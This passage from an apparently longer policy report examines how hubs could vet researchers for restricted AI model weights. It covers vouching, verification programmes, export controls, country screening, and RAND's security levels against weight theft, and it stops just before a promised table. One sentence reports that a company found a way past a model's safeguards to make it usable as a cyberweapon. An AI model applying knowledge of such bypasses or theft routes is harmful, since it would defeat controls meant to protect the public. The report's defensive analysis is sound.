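Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, build a scheme for biological AI tools around vouching. Nobody can reliably predict from a newly designed protein whether it would be dangerous, so filters on a tool's output will miss some threats. They would concentrate on the user instead, as banks do under the "know your customer" rules against money laundering. Their scheme would work as follows:

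1. The researcher applies through their own institution, such as a university, hospital or company laboratory.
2. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, decides whether the proposed use is legitimate, and checks government exclusion lists.
3. The host, meaning whoever runs the tool, grants access if it trusts the institution. For riskier tools it demands more evidence of good oversight, such as a biosafety committee or a clean compliance record.
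4. The host's software compares the tool's output with known pathogens, and a person looks into matches that don't fit the declared project.
5. The host also looks for suspicious patterns over time. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend anyone.

A researcher developing a flu vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but one who claimed to be studying mitochondria would have to explain why they were generating them.

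Researchers who misused a tool would lose access to it. An institution that repeatedly vouched for such people could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share a list of the people and institutions they had removed, so that those on it could not move to another host.

The fourth and fifth steps require hosted access. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that people who run a model locally escape these controls, and say developers must not open-source the tools the scheme covers. A vetted-researcher tier for weights could keep the first three steps and the shared list, but its penalties would be weaker because a university that lost its standing would still have the weights it had already downloaded. Being refused next year's models would matter to a university, but not to someone planning a single attack.

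The United States divides the work in a similar way for dangerous pathogens. A laboratory registers with the government, appoints a responsible official and controls access to the material, while the Department of Justice assesses the security risk of the people involved. A hub cannot normally search criminal records itself, so serious background checks would need comparable help from governments. Many countries have no system for providing it.

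Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-funded state could set up front institutions, and that someone with a genuine post could misuse a tool slowly and carefully. They leave each host to set the appeals process, the deadlines for decisions and the exact criteria for trusting an institution, though these details would decide whether the scheme was fair.

### NTI's criteria and case studies

Carter and Butchello provide a list of checks that a developer could start using now. Tools at their lowest risk level need none, and each level after that adds to the one before:

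- **Level 2:** The developer runs an automated check of the applicant's email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation. An institutional address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation is enough.
- **Level 3:** The developer confirms the applicant's identity with a call or a government document. It also looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a job at a relevant company. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the applicant takes it.
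- **Level 4:** The developer checks grant documents or evidence that the institution supports the project, and may contact a colleague who knows about the plans.

Companies that make DNA to order often ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution when an order resembles a pathogen's sequence. NTI's checks don't require this, even at level 4. That seems lenient for downloads, since a DNA company supplies one sequence at a time, while someone who has downloaded a model can generate as many designs as they like. A hub could require this signed approval at level 4 without much extra work.

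The framework draws on interviews with six organisations that had introduced or considered managed access. Costs were a bigger problem for the small organisations. One of these has software that disguises dangerous genetic sequences so that DNA companies' screening may miss them, and it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and money on lawyers. Another, a foundation that shares biological datasets, had already paid substantial legal fees because its contributors needed different licence terms. Several interviewees wanted standard licences that everyone could reuse.

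Two US national laboratories had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed, but they had difficulty with scientific publishing because most journals expect authors to share their models and data openly. Carter and Butchello report that several organisations had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

None of the six had vetted large numbers of strangers. The foundation mostly dealt with people it knew, one national laboratory shared its tools with selected collaborators, and the other laboratory worked only for federal agencies. The remaining three were still designing their systems. These cases are useful evidence about the cost of setting up a vetting system, but not about how often its checks fail.

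### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is the closest working example of a vetted download, because Google DeepMind sends the weights to approved applicants. On the request form, *AlphaFold 3*, applicants give their name, country, organisation, organisational email address and a web page confirming that the organisation exists. The company aims to respond within two to three business days and grants access at its sole discretion.

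Each applicant's file contains a unique identifier, which could help Google DeepMind trace a leaked copy to a request. Holders may share the weights only within their organisation, and universities interpret this differently. The University of Hong Kong tells each user to request and download a personal copy. According to the University of York's *AlphaFold 3*, people who complete a form should be added within 24 hours to the group that has access on the university's computing system. If York's users share one copy, the identifier would presumably lead to the university, not the person who leaked it.

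The programme shows that a developer can promise applicants a quick decision when it checks little more than affiliation. But its conditions are mainly meant to keep the model out of commercial use, so it is a poor test of whether such checks stop dangerous people.

### Verified users of hosted models

OpenAI and Anthropic vet people for hosted access to models with strong hacking skills. Their ordinary models block a lot of security work because attackers could use the same help, so security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

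OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in an internal test, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of advanced hacking requests with Blue access, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%.

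By September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company did not say how many applicants it had rejected. On its application form for organisations, it acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that individuals have to show a government identity document and sign in with a physical security key. Such a key would have made it harder for unregistered people to get UK Biobank's data through colleagues' accounts, though a colleague can lend a key as well as a password.

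OpenAI also had to remove some individuals' access after it found a fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply.

Anthropic introduced its current tiers in October 2026 with *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*. The requirements below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
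| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Verified identity, a description of the security work and basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of professional security testing, background checks and stronger security | Two weeks, but high demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids, and a review involving the US government | None |

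Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. A hub could do the same by giving applicants hosted access until it decides on their request for the weights.

Both companies offer only hosted access, so they can risk approving some people they are unsure about. A hub that hands over the weights of an equally capable model should ask for more evidence than either company does.

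### Vetted researchers under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines give vetted researchers data that the companies might prefer to keep to themselves. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU, and the law covers about 25 services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). These have included ChatGPT since August 2026, according to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*).

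To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is paying for the work. They must also show that the project needs the data to study risks to the EU, explain how they will protect that data, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides whether a researcher qualifies for access to a company's data, then sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it cannot turn researchers away because it dislikes their work. Article 40 covers data, not model weights, but a hub could divide the decision the same way.

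### The arithmetic of 50,000 requests

The hub in the earlier example expects 50,000 requests a year for Terrier, its invented code model. Suppose ten come from people who intend harm, and the hub's checks catch 90% of them but also reject 2% of everyone else. The hub would admit one malicious applicant and turn away about 1,000 honest ones.

More than 99% of the people the hub rejected would be honest, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is dishonest. A shared exclusion list should contain only people who have misused a model.

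At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours. If a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on applications, after holidays, training and meetings, the hub would need about 16 reviewers. If each review took two hours, it would need more than 60.

A stricter check might catch 99% of malicious applicants but reject 10% of honest ones. The hub would then admit a malicious applicant about once every ten years and turn away 5,000 honest people every year. This check could be worthwhile for a model that might contribute to mass deaths. For Terrier it might do more harm than good, because many of those people would be trying to protect hospitals and other organisations from attack.

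These error rates are assumptions, but a hub could measure some of them by hiring testers to submit false applications and counting how many got through. If reviewers caught 90 out of 100, their true detection rate for similar applications would probably be between 83% and 94%. The hub could not use such a test to learn how many real applicants intend harm.

Repeat applications would let in more malicious applicants. If each of the ten malicious applicants could apply five times under different names, with a 10% chance of approval each time, about four would get in. The hub should therefore link applications to a verified identity, so that people can apply again with better evidence but not under another name.

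Vouching changes both the workload and the errors. Suppose 2,000 institutions vouch for 40,000 of the 50,000 applicants. The hub spends eight hours assessing each institution in the first year and two hours in each later year. It spends three minutes on each vouched request and still spends half an hour on each of the other 10,000.

Institutions know their own staff, so suppose they wrongly reject only 0.5% of honest applicants. Suppose also that five of the ten malicious applicants have genuine posts at these institutions, and that the institutions catch only half of those five, because a dishonest colleague can look much like an honest one. The results are as follows.

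| Result per year | Hub reviews everyone | Institutions vouch for 40,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's work in the first year | 25,000 hours (16 staff) | 23,000 hours (14 staff) |
| Hub's work in later years | 25,000 hours (16 staff) | 11,000 hours (7 staff) |
| Honest applicants rejected | About 1,000 | About 400 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 1 | 3 |

Having institutions vouch for researchers saves the hub little work at first, and much of the work it saves later shifts to the institutions. If their officials spent 30 minutes on each request, as NIH estimates for new dbGaP requests, they would take on 20,000 hours of work in total, or an average of ten hours per institution.

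The number of malicious people admitted depends on how carefully institutions examine their own staff. If institutions also caught 90% of malicious applicants, the total would fall back to one. For its most dangerous models, a hub should probably review vouched applicants' projects itself, even though this would use up the time that vouching saved.

### Fairness to the people refused

A hub would reject some groups of honest applicants more often than others. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A reviewer can confirm a post at a famous university in a minute but may find almost nothing online about a small institute elsewhere. Rejecting that applicant is also safer for the reviewer, who is more likely to get into trouble for a leak than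 for an unfair refusal.

Automated checks can be just as hard on applicants. In the OpenAI forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia described about ten failed attempts with an identity card and a passport, although the country was on OpenAI's list of supported locations. Another user, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, passed the identity check but still did not get access. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI states that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

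Feldman and colleagues propose that institutions sponsor independent researchers by vetting them, submitting their requests and taking responsibility for their conduct. They also argue that people without an affiliation have little reason to use the most powerful biological tools, because they would need a laboratory to do anything useful with the designs. That argument applies much less to computer security, where many skilled people work alone. Even so, Anthropic restricts individuals to its lowest tier.

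An institution that sponsors an outsider risks its reputation and gains little, so many would probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues would count such refusals as a sign of risk, which is unfair to people who have no contacts at a university. A hub could instead pay a few non-profits to assess and sponsor independent researchers.

Published criteria help applicants who are legitimate but unusual, especially if there are several ways to qualify. For example, a small security company without a recognised accreditation can still get Anthropic's Red Team Access. The company needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, work order or client reference. Because published criteria also help dishonest applicants prepare, a hub should list the evidence it accepts but keep its methods for spotting forgeries private.

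A developer with sole discretion can refuse a researcher who has embarrassed it and give no reason. The hub may not be neutral either, particularly if its owner also makes models. Article 40 suggests letting an outside panel decide. The developer could submit evidence about an applicant's security but would have no vote, and the panel would have to give its reasons in writing.

Rejected applicants also need a way to appeal. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to turn down some eligible people by mistake. In its current programme, people can reapply after seven days.

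The hub could staff a proper appeals process. If all 1,009 people rejected in the first calculation appealed, and a second reviewer spent two hours on each appeal, the work would take about 2,000 hours, a little more than one person works full-time in a year. If those reviewers were right nine times out of ten, about 900 honest people would get access, along with roughly one more malicious applicant. For a model where even one more malicious applicant is too many, the hub could give people who win their appeals hosted access instead of a copy of the weights.

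## Sanctions, export controls and screening by country

A hub can decide how much evidence to require from someone it doesn't know, but the law may forbid some downloads even if the evidence is good. The restrictions come from sanctions, export controls and the developer's own licence.

Sanctions depend on who the recipient is. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and it bans most dealings with a few whole countries, such as North Korea. It can fine a company even if the company did not know its customer was on the list. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Congress limited OFAC's sanctions power through the Berman Amendment, which exempts "informational materials" from sanctions imposed under the main sanctions law. Whether model weights qualify is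 unsettled.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a BIS licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

A developer can also exclude a region in its licence, often to avoid that region's laws. Someone who ignores the exclusion breaks a private agreement, and the developer has to decide whether to sue.

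### Why a gate can bring export controls back

Public weights are generally outside US export controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not cover software or technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes posting it on an open website. A university in any country can therefore download a public model from Hugging Face without an export licence, even if the university is on a BIS list of restricted organisations.

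A vetted-researcher tier almost certainly doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because the developer chooses who gets the files and forbids recipients to share them. Weights in a click-through tier probably still count as published if anyone can accept the terms and the licence allows redistribution, but they may not if the licence forbids it.

Export controls can place more requirements on developers who restrict access to a model than on those who release it publicly. A developer may need no export licence to publish a dangerous model, but could need several to send the same model to 50 laboratories.

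The burden of export controls is often small in practice. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. Items not on the control list can go to most recipients without one, but not to embargoed countries, listed organisations or certain military users. The regulations cover everything located in the United States and American items anywhere in the world. A French developer that stored restricted weights on a hub's US servers could come under them, and so could a British holder who sent an American model to a colleague in Brazil.

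Universities usually rely on a separate exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exclusion would not cover weights that a laboratory received from a developer under a confidential agreement. It might not cover the laboratory's fine-tuned versions either, if the agreement barred the laboratory from publishing them.

Some files remain under export controls even after someone posts them online, including computer files that are ready for a machine to make a gun. BIS could try to write a similar rule for the weights of especially dangerous models. This would give it grounds to act against whoever published the weights, but it would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

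### Deemed exports inside a laboratory

US export controls can apply to a file that never leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Suppose a laboratory in Boston holds the weights of Terrier, the invented code model, and BIS requires a licence to send them to China. The laboratory would also need a licence to share the files with a Chinese doctoral student on a US student visa, even within the laboratory. If the student had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the laboratory would apply the rules for Canada. It would not need a licence to share them with a student who has a US green card.

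The laboratory would also have to work out what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. If a foreign student could search a shared server but never did, the laboratory probably has not committed a violation, although it would be wise to restrict the folder. A student who only sends prompts to Terrier, without seeing its weights, is in much the same position as a customer of a hosted model.

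BIS treated weights as technology in its one rule on the subject. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A developer might still argue that weights are similar to object code, which deemed exports do not include. Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

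### The 2025 rule on closed models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, including allies. BIS reasoned that someone could steal or divert the weights even when the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with good export controls. It planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

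Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability. Computation is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it would miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

The rule did not cover published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this and other exemptions for making the rule largely symbolic. But the rule would have greatly affected access tiers. A developer that gave vetted researchers a model above the threshold would probably have needed a licence for each foreign laboratory, and could have avoided this requirement by publishing the weights.

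The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies were due to start following it, so no one ever had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't remove the rule from the regulations until November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS also removed the category for model weights.

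### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government has restricted particular models without a general rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

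According to Rozenshtein, the government said a trusted company had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the reason given in the letter itself was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

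Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department regularly uses such letters to block sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it.

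The legal basis was doubtful because both models were hosted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. These objections would be much weaker against a similar letter about downloadable weights in a restricted tier, because the user receives the technology.

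Two weeks later, Commerce partly lifted the controls. Its second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The government was in effect running its own vetted tier, and it vetted institutions rather than each employee's nationality. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security risks, according to DW. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

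The Center for American Progress describes the result as "an emerging system of de facto licensing" for the most powerful American models. A hub with a restricted tier should prepare for the same treatment. It could stop new downloads within minutes, but it would also have to tell organizations that already had the files which of their staff could still open them. It could not identify those organizations from usernames and email addresses alone.

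### The US debate on open weights

The US administration has so far avoided restricting the release of American open-weight models. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, opposed export controls on them. A year later, the government set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models, but American open-weight models were exempt, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

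Politicians have worried more about Chinese models that Americans download. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Reuters reported in November that officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would affect Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

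Two days after that report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of their investigation. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy, that companies chose them for their price, performance and ease of customisation, and that the United States had no competitive alternative. In their first set of recommendations, they called for the country to build one. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to its list of restricted companies over claims of copying American models' abilities.

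*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other points. Computing power is an obvious candidate. The November rule that removed the category for weights also requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule can make it harder to run or improve a very large model, but it cannot stop anyone from downloading a model.

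Licensing the weights themselves could conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build speech protections into a licensing system.

### How a hub can screen by country

A hub has four common ways to screen applicants. It can look up the approximate location of their IP address, ask which country they live in, compare their names with sanctions lists, or compare their institutions with lists of restricted organisations. The first two take almost no effort, but the list comparisons produce possible matches that a person has to examine.

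Each method answers a slightly different question from the one the law asks, as these invented applicants show.

| Applicant | What the hub sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer in an embargoed country who uses a VPN, a service that relays traffic through another location | An address in Germany | Gets in by mistake |
| A Canadian who once logged in from an embargoed country while visiting family | An old address in that country | May stay blocked after going home |
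| A foreign doctoral student in Boston | An address in the United States | Gets in, although the laboratory may need a licence for a deemed export |
| A nurse who has the same name as an arms dealer | A match on a sanctions list | Waits until someone compares their dates of birth |
| An employee of a restricted company's subsidiary | A company name that is on no list | Gets in without anyone asking who owns the company |

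Asking for citizenship as well as location would identify the student's case, but the hub would have to hold more sensitive data. For many models the question would be unnecessary, because nationality matters only if an export control applies to the weights.

Arabic, Chinese and Russian names have several common spellings in the Latin alphabet, so name matching is unreliable unless the hub allows for different spellings, which takes much more work. If a loose search flagged 1% of Terrier's 50,000 expected applicants, checking those 500 people at 20 minutes each would take about 170 hours a year. The hub could manage that, but people with common names would have to wait every time they applied unless it saved the result of the earlier check.

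Checking applicants against lists of restricted institutions may soon take more work too. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the rule takes effect, a hub with restricted weights will have to find out who owns an applicant's employer, which is often hard.

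A large site can comply with sanctions without cutting users off completely, as GitHub has done. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Developers there lost their private repositories and paid services but could still use public repositories. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that the restrictions depended on people's residence and location, not their nationality, and that anyone flagged by mistake could fill in a form to regain access. In January 2021 GitHub announced that OFAC had given it a licence to offer its full service to developers in Iran.

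A model hub could likewise screen users of its restricted tiers but not of its public models, offer a quick way to correct mistakes, and ask the government for permission to serve ordinary researchers. Permission would be harder to get for a model with dangerous capabilities than for a site that stores mostly harmless code.

### Licences that exclude regions

Some developers exclude whole regions for commercial or legal reasons. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, grant no rights to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. They may still use products that other companies build with the models. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

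These exclusions are a poor guide to risk. Europeans are no more likely than Americans to misuse an image model, and the restriction protects the developer from regulators rather than the public from the model. IP address lookup is also a poor way to enforce the exclusions, because Meta's terms depend on where a person lives or a company has its main office. Lookup would admit a French tourist in New York, who has no licence, and block an American tourist in Paris, who has one.

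Developers can also refuse individual applicants without citing any rule. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, Hugging Face user hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider after it rejected their request for its SAM 3 image models. The applicant listed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, described non-commercial research on how robots handle objects, and offered to provide more information. Nobody in the thread gives a reason for the refusal, so the case is not evidence that Meta screens by country.

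When a hub refuses someone because of a sanctions list or an export rule, it should tell them which list or rule. The nurse in the table can clear up the mistake only if she knows that her name caused the refusal.

### What country screening achieves

A hub must obey sanctions and export controls whether or not they make anyone safer. It could also choose to exclude applicants from countries it considers hostile, and the case for doing so depends on what it wants to prevent.

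Withholding a model keeps a capability from a foreign government only if the model is better than what that government can already get. This condition is rarely met for China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that independent tests put it within one generation of the American frontier. Refusing a Chinese laboratory an American model weaker than Kimi K3 would achieve almost nothing. Even when an American model leads, as Terrier does, an intelligence service could apply through a front company abroad or steal a copy from an approved holder. Screening would make this harder and perhaps delay the service by some months.

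Excluding a country is even less efficient against individuals who want to cause harm. Suppose 5,000 of Terrier's 50,000 applicants come from one country, including two of the ten malicious ones. The hub's ordinary checks catch 90% of malicious applicants, so on average they would admit 0.2 of those two. Excluding the country would keep out that 0.2, but it would also turn away about 4,900 honest people whom the hub would otherwise have approved, or roughly 24,500 for each malicious applicant kept out. The stricter check considered earlier, which caught 99% of malicious applicants and rejected 10% of honest ones, would turn away about 4,400 for each additional malicious applicant kept out. Even if all ten malicious applicants came from the excluded country and none used a VPN, exclusion would do slightly worse on this ratio than the stricter check.

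Excluding Chinese scientists from restricted tiers on American hubs would disadvantage researchers everywhere to some extent. Many of the strongest models they can download and study are Chinese, and Chinese developers could exclude Americans in return. Users can also switch suppliers. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic and advertised it as a model people could use across borders.

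Screening by country makes most sense for a model like Terrier, which is clearly ahead of other models and has skills that an intelligence service would want. The hub could exclude a country until a set date to give software companies time to fix the flaws Terrier can find, and lift the exclusion sooner if a comparable model becomes public. For other restricted models, the hub would do better to check applicants against the lists the law requires and spend the rest of its reviewers' time on each applicant's project and institution.

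## Whether university labs can hold sensitive weights securely

An honest researcher who passes every check can still have the weights stolen. Before a hub hands over a copy, it needs to know which attackers the researcher's lab could keep out and whether the university can afford the security required.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual reference for judging how securely weights are held is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected machine. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

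| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Limited access, logs, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, outside testing, a response team on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal staff | No direct reading of the weights, repeated staff screening, two independent layers of defence |
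| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It presents the security levels as a rough guide, not a standard auditors could certify. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

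SL2 offers little protection against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. This matters for a hub because everyone in an approved laboratory is an insider.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the easiest one to take. If a developer protects its own weights at SL3 but sends them to 50 laboratories that protect them only at SL1, professional hackers who could not get past the developer's defences may still be able to steal the weights from one of the laboratories.

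Since 2024, AI companies and security specialists have built on these levels. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help expert teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that SL4 is now a recommendation for the whole industry, because Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

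RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also adapts the levels to the research ideas behind AI models. More than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and elsewhere are working on a standard for SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Most of this work concerns companies that make models, so a hub would have to adapt it for universities that receive them.

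### The standard US universities already know

Many US universities follow the NIST SP 800-171 standard for some of their research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote it for organisations outside the federal government that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. The version in general use has 110 requirements, which include giving people only the access they need, requiring two-step logins for most access, keeping logs, screening staff, escorting visitors, encrypting data on mobile devices, wiping old disks and preparing for break-ins.

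Since 25 January 2025, scientists who want human genomic data from any of 20 NIH repositories, including dbGaP, have had to attest that their computer systems meet this standard. The rule applies even when NIH does not fund the research, and it covers new agreements and renewals of older ones (University of Michigan, *ATTENTION*). Scientists who use a cloud service must attest that it complies too (University of Delaware, *NIH Security Requirements for Human Genomic Data*, 2025).

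In a webinar summarised in the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025), NIH told institutions that they could make a security attestation while still working towards full compliance, as long as they had a plan of action. A hub that copied this rule could send weights to a laboratory where most of the protections were planned but not yet in place.

### What compliance costs and how many manage it

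In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy on sensitive human data in the Federal Register (2025). Some of the replies, in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), describe the cost of meeting the security standard. Susan Tapert, a professor of psychiatry at the University of California San Diego, reported a quote of about $100,000 to set up an enclave that met all 110 requirements, plus $80,000 a year to run it. She said setup typically takes eight to 12 months.

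This is one quote, from someone who opposes applying the standard to all such data, so other universities may pay much less or more. The delay could be a bigger problem than the price, because public models may have caught up by the time the enclave is ready. A hub should therefore approve enclaves before it has a particular model to send them.

Few universities were fully compliant when NIH's rule took effect. EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for university technology staff, polled its members' community groups seven weeks later and received 121 responses. Only 8% to 13% said their institution complied, depending on the type of data. Just over half had a formal plan. When asked about obstacles, 76% mentioned a lack of staff and 66% a lack of money. The poll did not use a random sample, and several respondents may have worked at the same university, but people who join groups about security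 probably come from better-prepared institutions than average.

Staff shortages affect large universities too. A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) said that Northeastern University had one and a half full-time employees supporting research security compliance.

Universities can meet the standard in full. *Navigating CMMC Level 2 Certification in Higher Education* (EDUCAUSE, 2026) reports that UC San Diego has passed the Defense Department's certification against it. The department had planned to start generally requiring outside certification in November 2026 for contractors that handle this kind of information, but it suspended the deadline in July. EDUCAUSE (2026) had complained that the paperwork diverted money from security. *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026)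 reports that the department will rely on self-assessments and government-led evaluations until it finishes its review. A hub therefore can't count on most universities having an outside certificate.

### How far the standard goes towards RAND's levels

A university enclave that met NIST SP 800-171 would probably be close to SL2. The standard allows encrypted data on laptops, but to reach SL2 the university would have to keep the weights off them. It would also need physical security keys, an outside team to try breaking in, and qualified people on call at night and at weekends.

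SL3 is much harder to reach. RAND lists NIST SP 800-171 as one of dozens of measures at that level. People with access to the weights are screened extensively every six months, and no more than 20 people can make copies. The security team has at least two dozen members or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. Taken literally, that would mean 500 security staff at a university with 10,000 employees. RAND had AI companies in mind, and a hub could reasonably count only the people who work in or run the enclave. But even two dozen specialists are more than a single enclave could normally pay for.

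SL3 also conflicts with many researchers' wish to examine the weights directly. At this level, even authorised users cannot read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability software gives full access to the weights and so breaks this rule.

One of RAND's alternatives lets researchers run any code they like on a protected server but limits how much data each can take out, for instance to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 63 years to remove a 756-gigabyte model. However, a thief could compress the weights or take only the most useful part, so RAND advises assuming that the model is at least ten times smaller, which reduces the time to about six years. An intruder who controlled 50 accounts would need about six weeks, so the server should also limit the total for all users.

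### Who could hold which models

The table gives rough judgements, and individual institutions will be better or worse than their type suggests. It omits public models because they need no protection from theft.

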